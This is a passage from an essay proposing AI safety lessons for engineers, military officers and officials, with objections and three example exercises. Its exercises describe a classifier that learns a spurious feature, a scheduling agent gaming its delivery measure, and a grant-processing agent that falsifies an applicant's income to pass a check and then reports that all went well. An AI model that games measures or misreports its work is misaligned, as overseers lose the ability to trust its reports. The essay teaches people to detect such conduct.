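The most practical objection is that courses are already full. Pisan ran short of time in spring 2026 and dropped a planned unit in which students would build a language model from scratch. Jones thinks adding one session to BlueDot's course probably reduced attendance. But an instructor can often change an existing exercise instead of adding a new topic. The image classifier exercise at Texas, for example, would need only a few more minutes.

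*The material also goes out of date.* BlueDot revises its course every time it runs, and one Harvard student reported that Barak sometimes assigned papers published the same week. Few government departments could revise a compulsory course that often, but they wouldn't have to, because the explanation of how a system learns the wrong goal has held up since the coin experiment in 2021. The 2025 blackmail rates are already out of date, so a course designer could keep the explanation and replace one recent example each year.

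Some people find the subject speculative or partisan. One Harvard student wanted more debate, complaining that the course treated industry research on AI safety as "gospel" even though much of it was highly speculative. Barak disclosed in the syllabus that he also works at OpenAI. A reader of the teaching assistant's post worried instead that courses so close to OpenAI would dismiss the dangers of AI that improves itself.

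Some courses are also openly committed to one side. AISafety.com lists a six-week course in which participants discuss the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A civil service could hardly make that course compulsory, but it could require a lesson on the Hugging Face attack, which neither side disputes. Organizers can also recruit participants from different political backgrounds and encourage them to disagree, as GovAI's programme does.

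The best-supported objection is that students may leave alarmed but no more capable, as Weichert and colleagues' results suggest. The answer is to decide in advance what students should be able to do and then test whether they can.

### Three one-hour lessons

The lessons below are untested illustrations. Each could start with ten minutes on how systems come to pursue unintended goals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) defines specification gaming and goal misgeneralization briefly enough for a slide.

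#### An engineer looks for what never varied

This lesson adapts the classifier exercise from Texas. Engineers train an image classifier to separate cracked metal brackets from sound ones. The instructor has photographed every cracked bracket on a dark bench and every sound one on a pale bench, but doesn't tell the engineers. The classifier does well on new photographs taken the same way. The instructor then tests it on photographs with the benches swapped.

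If the classifier has learned to sort benches, it will now get every bracket wrong while sorting the benches perfectly. The engineers work out what happened, then compare it with a video of the coin experiment.

The objective is for the engineer to be able to name a feature that never varied, describe a wrong goal that would have earned the same score, and propose a test that would distinguish that goal from the intended one, using only a one-page description of how a company trained and tested an unfamiliar system.

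#### An officer tries to beat the measure

In Universal Paperclips, players learn about a runaway optimizer by acting as one. Officers could learn in a similar way, working in two groups. One group would write a measure of success for an AI agent that schedules supply trucks, and the other would play the agent and try to score as highly as possible.

Suppose the first group chooses the number of deliveries per day. There are ten trucks and an eight-hour day. A round trip takes one hour to the nearby outposts and eight hours to a distant one.

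| Plan | Nearby deliveries | Distant deliveries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten trucks serve the nearby outposts | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Six trucks serve the nearby outposts and four the distant one | 48 | 4 | 52 |

The first plan scores much higher, but the soldiers at the distant outpost get nothing. Officers already learn that orders should convey the commander's intent, so that subordinates can still serve it when the literal instructions no longer fit the situation. The instructor can point out that an agent may follow the measure without serving the intent. The groups then swap roles and try to write a better measure.

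The objective is for the officer, given the instructions for a new agent, to be able to describe one way the agent could satisfy them while defeating the commander's intent, and to name one observation, other than the agent's own report, that would reveal it.

#### An official decides whether to approve

Officials could practise on an agent that processes grant applications. The instructor would first show them the summary, in which the agent reports that everything went well, and then the activity log, which shows that the agent changed an applicant's stated income so that the form would pass an automatic check. The officials would then discuss what the agent left out of its summary, how to undo the change and whom to tell.

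For the test, each official gets ten new summaries with short logs and has two minutes to approve or stop each one. Five logs contain an action outside the agent's task, and five contain only legitimate actions, some of which look unusual.

The objective is for the official to stop at least four of the five bad cases and approve at least four of the five good ones. Someone guessing would have about a 3.5% chance of passing. An official who had only become more anxious about AI would stop all ten and fail.
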